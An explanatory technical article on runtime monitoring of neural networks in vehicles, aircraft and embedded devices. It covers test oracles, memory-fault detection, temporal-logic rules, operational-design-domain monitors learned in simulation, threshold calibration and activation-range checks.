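# Runtime safety and security monitoring of AI systems with tests and test-derived checks

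## Why AI systems are tested and monitored after release

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while it is in use, in addition to the testing its developers did before release. Many runtime checks are test-derived, meaning that they reuse inputs, expected outputs, pass/fail rules or limits from that earlier testing.

The AI systems covered here are mostly neural networks inside vehicles, aircraft and small devices. A neural network is a kind of machine-learning model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a mathematical function that learns patterns from data during training and then makes predictions on new data. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, which are stored in the device's memory. An inference is one run of the trained model on one input. For example, the model might take a camera image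 and output a list of objects with their positions. In a car, the model runs on an embedded system, which is a computer built into a larger machine to do a particular job. It usually has little memory and power to spare and a deadline for each answer. Some of the same checks also work on language models that customers use over a network.

### A memory fault in a vehicle's camera system

Suppose that a memory cell in a car's computer fails during a drive, so that one bit in the weights of its object-detection network always reads 1. Engineers call this a stuck-at fault, and the bit can also stick at 0. The network keeps running and lists objects in the usual format, but some of the objects do not exist. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated such faults in YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on a sequence of 126 images from a vehicle's front camera.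 They counted a false object as persistent if it occupied roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images, about half a second of video, because a car's tracking software can smooth over an error in a single image. About 3% of random stuck-at faults in the weights produced persistent false objects, which on average covered more than 83% of the image.

YOLOv3's confidence scores did not expose the fault, because they rose when it changed the network's detections. Qutub and colleagues also injected single bit flips, each of which changes one stored bit. In images where a flip altered the detections, average confidence was 0.99 or higher, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 without the fault. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, produced almost no ghosts but lost between 10% and 33% of the objects it had previously found, while its confidence barely changed. Most flips did no damage. Depending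 on the network and the type of fault, detections changed in between 0.4% and 4.2% of images.

Physical hardware can also fail silently. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, exposed a small computer board to a proton beam while it classified images from a pool of ten. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no bird. The program kept returning answers every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The operating system logged no related error, power readings were in range, and a test of 0.5% of the memory had passed just before the block. A watchdog that relied on these signals would not have detected the failure. One episode under a beam gives no failure rate for ordinary use, but it shows that the failure can happen outside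 a simulation.

### Tests, oracles and monitors

Comparing each answer with the image's known label exposed the 39 wrong answers. That comparison is a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a system's output in a test is correct. A test is a run of the system on a chosen input together with a judgement of the result. Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that the purpose of a test is to discover potential faults. William Howden's 1981 description of oracles, which DevelopSense quotes, allows for tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal statements of requirements. Checks during operation often use a golden response as the oracle, which is an output that engineers recorded from a known good system to compare with later outputs.

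*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two kinds of oracle mistake, the miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and the false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound one has failed. The oracle in the proton experiment could miss faults that changed the scores but not the winning class, because it kept only the winning class.

A car on the road has no labels to check its camera network's outputs against. Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". It is acute in live operation, because a car with an independent source of the right answer would hardly need the neural network that interprets its camera images. A runtime monitor, a component that observes a running system and reports any breach of a stated condition, therefore usually has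 to work with something weaker than the right answer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews monitors for networks that interpret sensor signals. It stresses that a safety monitor should be simple enough to be highly reliable, and should trigger a corrective action as well as detect the problem. One such action is to hand over to a simpler, better verified fallback controller.

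### What testing before release leaves open

Developers test a system for its operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend it to work. Ferreira and colleagues point out that complete validation is impossible even inside that domain, because camera images can vary in too many ways. For example, a network with no category for dogs may receive an image of a dog crossing the road, and a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images may receive images of people in winter coats. These are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike those the developers used for training and testing. Fog, snow or a failing camera sensor will produce more of them. Ferreira and colleagues warn that some out-of-distribution inputs do no harm and some familiar ones lead to errors, and they prefer to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions.

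A system's surroundings can also change permanently. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, where the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, where the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. A new road layout is an example of data drift, and a new meaning for an old road sign would be concept drift.

Hardware can also develop faults after release. Meta (2025), which runs large fleets of AI servers, reports silent computing errors at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, and says that a device may begin to fail its computational checks only after months of use. Data-centre figures do not carry over directly to cars, but no factory test can detect wear that develops during use. The stored model can also change through a memory error, a faulty update or tampering, and the old test results then apply to a model that the device no longer runs.

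Ordinary software monitoring, which watches for crashes, delays and overload, catches little of this. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. The evidence for more specialised monitors is also limited. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

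### Accident or attack

Safety concerns harm from unintended failures and security concerns harm that somebody is trying to cause, but a wrong, well-formed output rarely shows which of the two is at work. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They assumed that bits in the weights may flip because of cosmic radiation, an unstable voltage, or an attacker who deliberately corrupts the memory. Wrong outputs caused by inputs can be just as ambiguous. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an attacker who paints black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for lane markings. A careless road repair could have the same effect.

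In the simulated drives of Zhao and colleagues, randomly placed flips hardly raised the hazard rate above that of a fault-free system, while flips that the researchers had searched for often caused hazards. A check that catches 99 of every 100 random faults may therefore still miss the few that an attacker would pick, and more trials with random faults are unlikely to reveal this.

### Persistent and single-input failures

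How long a failure lasts often matters more to the design of a check than the motive behind it. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) calls an anomaly persistent if its cause stays active across many inferences, as a corrupted weight or a degraded sensor does. It calls an anomaly transient if it affects only one inference, as with an isolated strange image or a single adversarial example (an input altered to make the model err). "Single-input failure" is a clearer name for the second kind, because hardware engineers also use "transient" for a brief physical event, which can have lasting effects. A cosmic ray strikes once, but if it corrupts a weight, the model keeps using the wrong value until it is restored or reloaded.

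A persistent failure gives a monitor repeated chances. Suppose that a monitor flags 20% of the inferences that run on a corrupted model, and that the flags are independent of each other. The chance of at least one flag in $n$ inferences is then

$$1-(1-0.2)^n,$$

which is about 89% for $n=10$. With a single-input failure $n$ is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. (Successive camera images resemble each other, so real flags are not independent and the gain is usually smaller.) Repetition multiplies mistakes as well: a monitor that flags 1% of healthy inferences has a chance of almost 10% of flagging at least one in ten. This is why Sateesan and Dushku combine the flags from several inferences before declaring a persistent fault. Their monitor reliably detected weight corruption that damaged accuracy, given several consecutive inferences. At a limit of 1% false flags it could not reliably pick out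 individual out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs.

### Supplying inputs and observing

Field testing means running tests in the environment where the product is in use, with inputs supplied by the tester or a program acting for the tester. In runtime verification, a monitor only observes the system and compares the record of what it does with a stated property. Bertolino, Braione and colleagues reviewed 80 studies in *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* and left out work centred on runtime verification, which they regard as a different technique. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) give guidelines for both together in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, reasoning that developers cannot guarantee a robot's correct behaviour at design time.

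Bertolino and colleagues divide field-based testing by where the test runs and on what:

- Ex-vivo testing takes place in the development environment with data from the field. A car maker might replay recordings from customers' cars in its laboratory.
- Offline testing takes place in the field, on a separate instance of the system, such as a second copy of the network in the car's computer.
- Online testing takes place in the field, on the operational system itself.

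"Offline" here does not refer to a network connection. It also differs from the "offline" in "offline monitoring", a term Caldas and colleagues use for analyzing logs after the event.

Only an online test sends its input through the weight damaged by the stuck memory cell. A replay in the laboratory would run on sound memory and pass. A second copy of the network in the car would use other memory cells and would probably pass too. But online testing is also the kind most likely to disturb the system, and Bertolino and colleagues describe it as common practice among some providers where the software has no safety-critical role. The network in a car does have such a role, so isolating tests from live control becomes a separate design problem.

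### Four kinds of check

Some test-derived checks only observe the system during operation. The simplest kind applies a pass/fail rule or a tested limit to live behaviour, such as a rule that a vehicle ahead cannot jump 30 metres between one image and the next. Another kind compares the network's internal activity, the intermediate numbers between input and output, with activity recorded when the network was working correctly.

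The remaining two kinds of check supply inputs to the model. One re-runs the model on an altered copy of the live input and applies a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. For example, the model should detect the same pedestrians in a slightly brighter version of a street scene. The other runs the model on stored test inputs, which the device keeps on board or nearby only for checking, and compares the outputs with golden responses.

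| Check | What it needs | Failures it can reveal | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or limit on live behaviour | A rule that works without the right answer; access to live inputs or outputs | Persistent and single-input failures that break the rule | Wrong outputs within the limits |
| Internal activity against healthy records | Records from healthy runs; access to intermediate values | Persistent and single-input failures that push activity out of its usual range | Wrong outputs with ordinary activity |
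| Re-run on altered live inputs | At least one extra inference per checked input; a metamorphic relation | Inputs on which the answer is unstable; some persistent faults | Errors that recur on every copy |
| Stored test inputs | Storage; golden responses; time for extra inferences | Persistent changes in hardware or model that alter the stored inputs' outputs | Any single bad live input; faults that the stored inputs do not trigger |

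Only stored test inputs come with a recorded answer, but they can't show whether the system is handling the current camera image correctly. If a dog walks into the road while the hardware and weights are intact, every stored input will pass even if the system fails to recognize the dog.

### Coverage, false alarms and delay

Fault coverage is the share of listed faults that a set of tests detects. If engineers simulate 2,000 listed stuck-at faults and 1,900 of them change the system's output for at least one stored test input, the coverage is 95%. The figure excludes faults that the engineers didn't list, and a harmless fault counts as much as one that makes the system miss a pedestrian.

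The false-positive rate is the share of healthy inferences that a monitor flags. A monitor that flags 100 out of 10,000 healthy inferences has a rate of 1%. At that rate, a camera network that processes 30 images a second would produce 1,080 false flags an hour.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or attack to the alarm. Suppose a car runs a stored test input every 200 milliseconds and needs 10 milliseconds to run it and compare the result. If a fault begins just after one test starts and only the next test catches it, the alarm comes about 210 milliseconds after the fault begins. At 20 metres per second, the car travels about 4 metres in that time. Whether this is fast enough depends on the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a system can run with a fault before a hazard may arise. If that interval is 150 milliseconds, the alarm can come too late however good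 the test's coverage is.

Tests that find faults sooner can also miss more of them. Meta (2022) compared short tests run alongside normal work on its servers with longer tests run while a machine is out of production. Within 15 days, the short tests found 70% of the data corruptions that the longer tests might take about six months to find. Only the longer tests found the other 30%, so Meta runs both.

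## Turning test rules and test results into monitors

Developers who have tested a system can build a monitor from the rules they used to judge the tests or from the record of which tests failed. They can reuse a rule almost unchanged if the device can evaluate it on live data. For example, the device can check that a taxiing aircraft never rolls backwards without needing labelled images. The record of failures helps when nobody can write the rule in advance, such as a rule for which light conditions a camera network can handle. In that case, developers run many simulations, fit a model to the boundary between passing and failing conditions, and use that model as the monitor.

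### Writing a test oracle as a formula

A requirement must be written in a formal language before a program can check it. *Test oracle observation at runtime*, a method description from the European research project VALU3S, uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured values change over time. Its example is a requirement that a voltage rise from its minimum to its maximum within a set time. A formula in this language classifies recorded behaviours as good or bad, so the same formula can serve as the oracle, or pass/fail check, in a laboratory test and later as a monitor in the product. Evaluating the formula takes little computation and requires no model of the system. However, it checks only the behaviour that actually occurs, and some requirements cannot be expressed in the language.

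The basic unit of a formula compares a signal with a number, such as "speed is greater than 5". Engineers join these units with "not", "or", "always" and "eventually within 5 seconds". A formula can give more than a yes or no. Its robustness value measures how far the signal is from breaking the rule, or how badly it has broken it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that computes this value for robots and vehicles. The calculation starts from three definitions:

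$$\rho(x>c)=x-c,\qquad \rho(\text{not }A)=-\rho(A),\qquad \rho(A\text{ or }B)=\max(\rho(A),\rho(B)).$$

"Always" takes the smallest value in its time window and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the behaviour satisfies the rule. In one of the library's examples, a signal must stay at or below 1.1. Its robustness is its distance from the limit at the worst moment, which is +0.048 for a signal that peaks just under the limit and −0.198 for one that overshoots.

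### A braking rule on a short trace

Take the rule that if an obstacle is nearer than 10 m, braking must start within 0.3 s. Let $d$ be the distance in metres and $b$ the brake command as a percentage of full braking, and suppose that braking has started once $b$ reaches 10. The rule is then

$$\text{always}\big(d<10\ \rightarrow\ \text{eventually}_{[0,\,0.3]}\ (b\ge 10)\big).$$

The table shows a car approaching an obstacle at 8 metres per second, with two versions of what the brakes might do.

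| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Prompt braking (%) | Late braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 40 | 30 |

"If A then B" holds whenever A is false or B is true, so the rule's robustness at any instant is the larger of $d-10$ and the highest brake value in the next 0.3 s minus 10. At 0.2 s, $d-10$ is −0.4. With prompt braking, the highest brake value up to 0.5 s is 25, which gives +15, so the car satisfies the rule. With late braking, the highest value is 6, which gives −4. The robustness is then −0.4, which is negative, so the car breaks the rule.

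That −0.4 is a distance. The car would have passed if the obstacle had been 0.4 m further away, but an engineer wants to know that the brakes were 4 percentage points short. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library has a variant that treats the inputs as fixed and measures only the outputs, and here it gives −4. The variant also identifies empty passes, where the drive has not yet exercised the rule. At 0.0 s, for example, the ordinary robustness is +1.2 although the brakes are idle, because the obstacle is still far away, while the variant gives plus infinity.

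A live monitor can't evaluate the situation at 0.2 s until 0.5 s, because the brakes might still respond in time. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula to refer only to the past. It requires that if an obstacle was nearer than 10 m exactly 0.3 s ago, the brakes have reached 10% at some point since. By the time the alarm comes, the car has travelled another 2.4 m. Engineers have to count this 0.3 s wait as part of the detection delay.

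Sampling adds a smaller error. The car crosses the 10 m line at 0.15 s, between two samples, so the true deadline is 0.45 s. Brakes that reached 10% at 0.48 s would violate the requirement but still pass the check.

### A passive monitor on a vehicle network

Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman (2014), in *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing*, tried oracle reuse on an automotive development platform. Their passive monitor read the messages that the vehicle's computers already exchanged, and the researchers had only limited access to the source code. They used it on a test rig that connected real vehicle hardware to simulated surroundings and on logs from a prototype vehicle, and found violations of important safety requirements in both.

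The messages described the state of the car but often left out the control software's intended action, so the researchers had to infer it from a few variables. Messages also arrive at different rates. A value that updates on every fourth sample looks frozen for three samples and then jumps, which can break a rule about how fast it may change even when the car is behaving correctly. Mode changes caused a similar problem. When a driver-assistance function switches on, the monitor has no valid history for its variables, so it needs a warm-up period before its verdicts are meaningful. Rules that worked on the rig also needed care on the real vehicle because the two behaved differently.

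Later designs build such allowances into the formulas. In an aircraft monitor from 2024, almost every rule applies only while the function it checks is active, and the rules tolerate short, infrequent violations, which would otherwise cause too many false alarms. As a result, the monitor also ignores short real failures.

### From simulated taxiing to onboard rules

That aircraft monitor comes from work at NASA's Ames Research Center on an autonomous centreline tracker, which steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A simple controller steers according to these estimates. Engineers can easily say that the aircraft must stay near the line, but they can't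 tell from the network's design when the aircraft will fail to do so.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) therefore combines two tools. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) explores the tracker's behaviour before deployment, and R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) checks formulas on board, typically once or ten times a second.

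SYSAI first chooses a starting position and heading. A flight simulator then simulates the full run down the runway, which takes about three minutes, and SYSAI records the largest cross-track error. It uses the result to update a statistical model that predicts this error for untried starting points. It then picks the runs that will improve the model most, with extra attention to the region where safe runs turn into unsafe ones. This selection saves a lot of time, because trying every combination of ten values for each of four conditions would take 10,000 runs, or about three weeks.

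The results depended heavily on how far a run could stray from the centreline and still count as a success. With a 30-foot limit, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet all of them did. With the 40-foot limit, runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it. SYSAI traced the boundary of the safe starting region, and R2U2 approximates it with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, so that the onboard check is quick.

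He and colleagues then varied the time of day. The tracker did well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) turned such findings into 28 monitored requirements. The table gives some examples.

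| Condition that R2U2 checks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is not right of the centreline and still pointing right for more than 10 seconds | A safety requirement |
| The starting position and heading lie inside the safe region | The boundary found by SYSAI |
| Local time is between 9:00 and 14:30 | Simulated success rates by time of day |
| The network's outputs neither freeze for long nor jump | Expected behaviour of the network |
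| No lasting obstruction covers a sensitive part of the camera image | Failure analysis and SYSAI's map of sensitive areas |

The last step still requires much judgement, as the time limit shows, because a boundary on a graph does not determine how much margin to leave. He and Schumann write that performance drops after 2 p.m., yet their rule allows operation until 2:30, and the earlier analysis put the end of the good period nearer 1 p.m.

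The check for dirt on the camera lens uses the simulations more fully. The researchers placed a black square at different points in the image and measured how badly the tracker performed with the square at each point. The square did no harm in many places, but it was dangerous near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel. On board, a conventional algorithm locates any obstruction, and the monitor compares its position with these results. The monitor then checks that the obstruction persists before raising an alarm. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would shut the network down far more often than necessary.

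SYSAI also compared two versions of the network. One performed better overall and the other handled dirt better, so the monitor can switch to the second when dirt appears in a sensitive area. The 2023 version of the work, by He and Schumann, gives a similar rule for poor visibility: the monitor may switch networks if the local time is after 11:00, the image has been too blurred for 10 seconds, and the other network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. The 10-second and 20-second conditions keep the system from switching back and forth.

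These papers explain in unusual detail how they derive rules from simulations. They do not report how many failures the finished monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises, so they show how to build a monitor more than how well it protects a system.

### Learning a monitor of the operational design domain

SYSAI leaves engineers to write the formulas. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, learns the monitor itself from labelled simulation runs. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing network from Boeing that also estimates cross-track error from camera images. They wanted a monitor of the operational design domain, one that would warn when conditions no longer suited the network. It took five steps to build:

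1. The researchers described the possible scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for random environments. The time ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., it rained in a third of cases, and the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. They ran 500 simulations and judged each against a rule: the aircraft must come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
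3. They kept only signals that the aircraft could observe reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues advise against relying on the camera images or the network's own output here, because those are what the monitor is supposed to check.
4. They cut the runs into short windows and labelled each window by what happened next. A window counted as safe if the aircraft met the rule in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps later. The gap gives the system time to react.
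5. They fitted a decision tree, a series of simple yes/no questions, to the labelled windows. They weighted the errors so that the tree would raise more false alarms and miss fewer dangerous situations.

The first monitor used only weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, again because of the aircraft's shadow. But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet from the start, where long black skid marks covered the white centreline. None of the monitor's signals described skid marks, so more training on the same signals would not have helped. Torfah and colleagues added information about skid marks and extended the window to ten time steps. The second monitor handed over to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on skid marks, and handed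 back once the aircraft had passed them. They illustrate the improvement with example runs and give no error rates.

*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by some of the same researchers, does give numbers. It describes monitors trained for simulated cars that carry 15 different neural controllers. The monitor uses the weather, time of day, road type and distance to other road users to estimate the probability that each controller will break the safety rule, and selects the controller with the lowest probability. If even that controller is not trustworthy enough, the monitor switches to a slow but safe fallback. During training, the method repeatedly simulates the combination of controller and conditions for which its prediction is most uncertain. A lane-keeping task had 140 possible combinations of conditions,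 and a city task with pedestrians had 700.

When each controller had specialized in different conditions, averaging their outputs broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping simulations and almost 90% of the city ones, while the monitors did much better. The researchers also set the confidence limit by the rate of unnecessary handovers they would accept, from 5% to 30%. With these limits, the share of safe drives rose to at most 80% in lane keeping and 70% in the city. In conditions that the controllers' training had not covered, every method failed in more than half of the simulations, although handing over more readily helped.

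### Signals that the device can measure

The skid marks point to a general weakness of rules and learned boundaries, which can only use what the device measures. The most useful quantity is often missing. In NASA's tracker, for example, the rule against drifting right uses the cross-track error, but the monitor gets that number from the network it is checking. If a shadow leads the network to report that the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft can drift towards the edge without breaking the rule. He and Schumann acknowledge that their signals contain no ground truth. They add a navigation source such as GPS, but do not treat its readings as verified either. Rules about the time of day or a blurred image avoid this problem, but they describe conditions in which the network may fail and can't detect the failure itself.

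Luque-Cerpa and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem. Their monitor easily chose the right controller for clear weather at noon, but it confused heavy rain at noon with heavy rain at sunset. This did little damage because the two controllers performed almost equally well. If a monitor can't distinguish a dangerous condition from a safe one, it will either miss the danger or raise false alarms in the safe condition.

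Simulation can hide how hard it is to get the facts a monitor needs, because a simulator has complete information about its own world. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), monitors check a language-model agent that supports decisions in simulated missions. The monitors read the locations of casualty records, the designated landing zones and the planned routes directly from the simulation. On a real mission, they would have to get these facts from reports and sensors that may be wrong.

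Practitioners also struggle to find conditions worth checking. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four participants said they could see their models only as black boxes. Engineers in that position cannot set limits on a network's internal activity and have little idea how the model is likely to fail. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that some properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take longer to evaluate than the system's deadlines allow. A test oracle can use all of these properties, because a test engineer can wait until the run ends and inspect the simulator's records.

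### Boundaries learned in simulation

A learned boundary, unlike a written requirement, may also fail to hold outside the simulator it was learned in. The braking rule is sensible on any road, but the safe starting region for the NASA tracker applies to one network in one simulator. If the simulated shadows are paler than real ones, or the simulated camera has less noise, the real boundary lies somewhere else. The monitor cannot detect this because it compares live conditions only with the simulated boundary.

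The usual reply is that engineers can keep correcting the boundary. Torfah and colleagues suggest a loop in which engineers start with a candidate monitor, simulate the system with and without it, look for missed failures and false alarms, and use these counterexamples to improve the monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* develops the same idea for monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its design conditions. Data from operation can enter the loop too. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends that monitors record situations missing from the training data, so that developers can turn them into new scenarios.

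This reply is convincing for failures that leave a trace. If an aircraft runs over wet paint and leaves the centreline, engineers can add wet paint to the simulator and retrain the monitor. Counterexamples from the simulator alone help less, because they share its mistakes. But field data is better at revealing missed failures than at showing that a monitor is too cautious. When a monitor hands control to a fallback, nobody sees what the network would have done, so a justified alarm and a needless one can look the same in the logs. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation, but then they depend on the simulator again.

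### Setting alarm limits by testing

A monitor with the right signals still needs a threshold at which to raise the alarm. Requirements rarely supply one for quantities such as a network's uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues propose testing systematically around known failures and safety boundaries, and recording how each quantity changes as behaviour goes from normal to unsafe. They stress that a threshold found this way is empirical evidence and carries no formal guarantee. Many designs do not set thresholds this way. *RobResilience* (2026), a framework for protecting robots against attacks, uses thresholds fixed in advance, tests them only in simulation, and leaves realistic values to future work.

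Several recent robot monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from a batch of successful test runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies it to robots that run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The monitor gives every moment of a run a failure score. The researchers use successful runs that were kept out of training to work out how the score normally changes over time. For each run in a second successful group, they measure the most that its score rises above this normal course. They then set the limit so that, say, 95% of these runs stay below it throughout. The limit varies over the run because a score that is normal while the robot is grasping an object may be alarming while it is standing still.

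If new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the method guarantees that at most about 5% of successful new runs will trigger an alarm. This limit applies to whole runs, whereas a false-positive rate counts single inferences. Because the calibration uses no failed runs, the method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that new runs match the calibration conditions only approximately when the robot has not met the task before.

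Calibration details can change a monitor's results. *ReAP* (2026), another robot monitor, has one part that detects current failures and one that predicts future ones. Its developers calibrate six kinds of limit, which differ in how progress through a task is measured and in whether the limit is set for each moment or for the whole run. They calibrate the two parts separately, and either can raise the alarm. If each part falsely flags 5% of successful runs, together they could falsely flag up to 10%.

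*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that help maintain machines, shows how a limit can fail in use. The monitor was meant to flag no more than 5% of the time windows from a healthy machine, but limits calibrated on separate windows flagged more than that in some configurations. In operation, a window enters the monitor's history only if it passes, so one false alarm changes the history available for later windows. Calibrating on complete sequences brought every version below 5% on both datasets, but the wider limits also made real faults easier to miss.

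The designers then calibrated the monitor on simulated machines that ran smoothly and used it on machines that switched between operating patterns. Over ten repetitions, the monitor flagged 4.0% of healthy windows on average, but in one repetition it flagged 6.1%, above the target. They conclude that calibration data must come from the operating patterns the monitor will be used on.

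## Comparing a network's internal activity with recorded healthy activity

The monitors described so far require someone to decide which signals and conditions matter. When developers can't do that, they can record how the network behaves when it is working properly. They run an uncorrupted copy on known data and save summaries, such as an average or a maximum, of its inputs, intermediate values and outputs. In operation, a monitor computes the same summaries for each live inference and flags any inference with a summary outside its recorded range. The monitor needs no label for the live input, and it needs no extra inference because the network already produces the intermediate values.

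A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on a single number, called its activation. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, so a neuron is either off (zero) or on (positive).

### Stored patterns and boxes

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early version of the method that records only which neurons are on. It runs the training images through the trained network again and stores the on/off patterns of one late layer separately for each class, keeping only patterns from images the network classified correctly. It then flags a live image if its pattern is not among those stored for the class the network chose. For example, a scooter that the network mistakes for a car may produce a pattern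 that no car in the training data produced.

Exact matching is too strict, so the monitor can tolerate a few neurons that differ. On unseen images of handwritten digits, exact matching flagged 7.66% of images, and the network had misclassified about 11% of those. Allowing two neurons to differ reduced the flagged share to 0.6%, of which about 32% were misclassified, but the monitor also missed more errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of all the images. Exact matching caught about 69% of these errors, while the looser monitor caught about 16%.

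Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, also recorded the size of each activation. For each class, they stored the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and these ranges together form a box. In their two-neuron example, the training inputs of one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A live input with values of 0.03 and 0.35 lies inside this box, while one with 0.03 and 0.45 lies outside. A single box around a class can contain much empty space, so they first grouped similar activations and drew a box around each group. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The stored-pattern method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, although Cheng and colleagues had avoided this by monitoring only the most influential quarter of such a layer.

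A box checks each neuron separately. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, point out that two activations can each be ordinary while their combination is not, such as when two neurons that normally rise together move in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the healthy average, accounts for such correlations. Other researchers kept the boxes and extended them. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records the activations behind wrong classifications. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, monitor several layers and replace the yes/no verdict with a score that counts how many values fall outside the nearest box.

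### How memory faults show up in activations

Most of this work aimed to detect unfamiliar images. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, also aimed to detect memory faults. They found that a damaging memory fault typically raises a few activations enormously, while noise or blur in the image shifts many activations slightly.

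The enormous values come from the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, which sets the number's scale. If a weight is 0.5 and its highest exponent bit flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If its last bit flips instead, it changes by about 0.00000006, which will almost certainly have no meaningful effect on the network.

Because the traces are so distinct, a monitor can find them with very few measurements. For the object detector YOLOv3, Geissler and colleagues reduced the monitor's input from 825 summaries across 75 layers to two summaries from two layers. The monitor still caught 96.7% of harmful errors, down from 98.4%. Across the networks they tested, monitoring added as little as 0.3% to computing time. However, they trained the monitor on examples of the faults it was meant to find, and about two thirds of their data was faulty. Real faults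 are far rarer, so a much smaller share of alarms in a car would be genuine.

### TERMon's eight summaries

TERMon, the monitor by Sateesan and Dushku, learns from healthy runs only and is small enough to build as a circuit beside the network. It uses eight summaries, which they call features:

| Where TERMon measures | Features |
|---|---|
| Input image | Mean; standard deviation |
| First convolutional layer (an early layer that responds to small local patterns) | Mean activation; share of activations that are zero |
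| First fully connected layer (a late layer that combines the whole image) | Largest activation |
| Output | Highest class probability; gap between the two highest; entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) |

A device can compute the first five as the values arrive by keeping running sums, a count of zeros and the maximum so far, so it doesn't need to store a whole layer's values.

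The developers choose a false-positive budget $\alpha$, here 1%, and divide it equally among the $d=8$ features and the two ends of each range. For each class, the healthy range of a feature runs between the quantiles

$$\frac{\alpha}{2d}=0.0625\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{\alpha}{2d}=99.9375\%.$$

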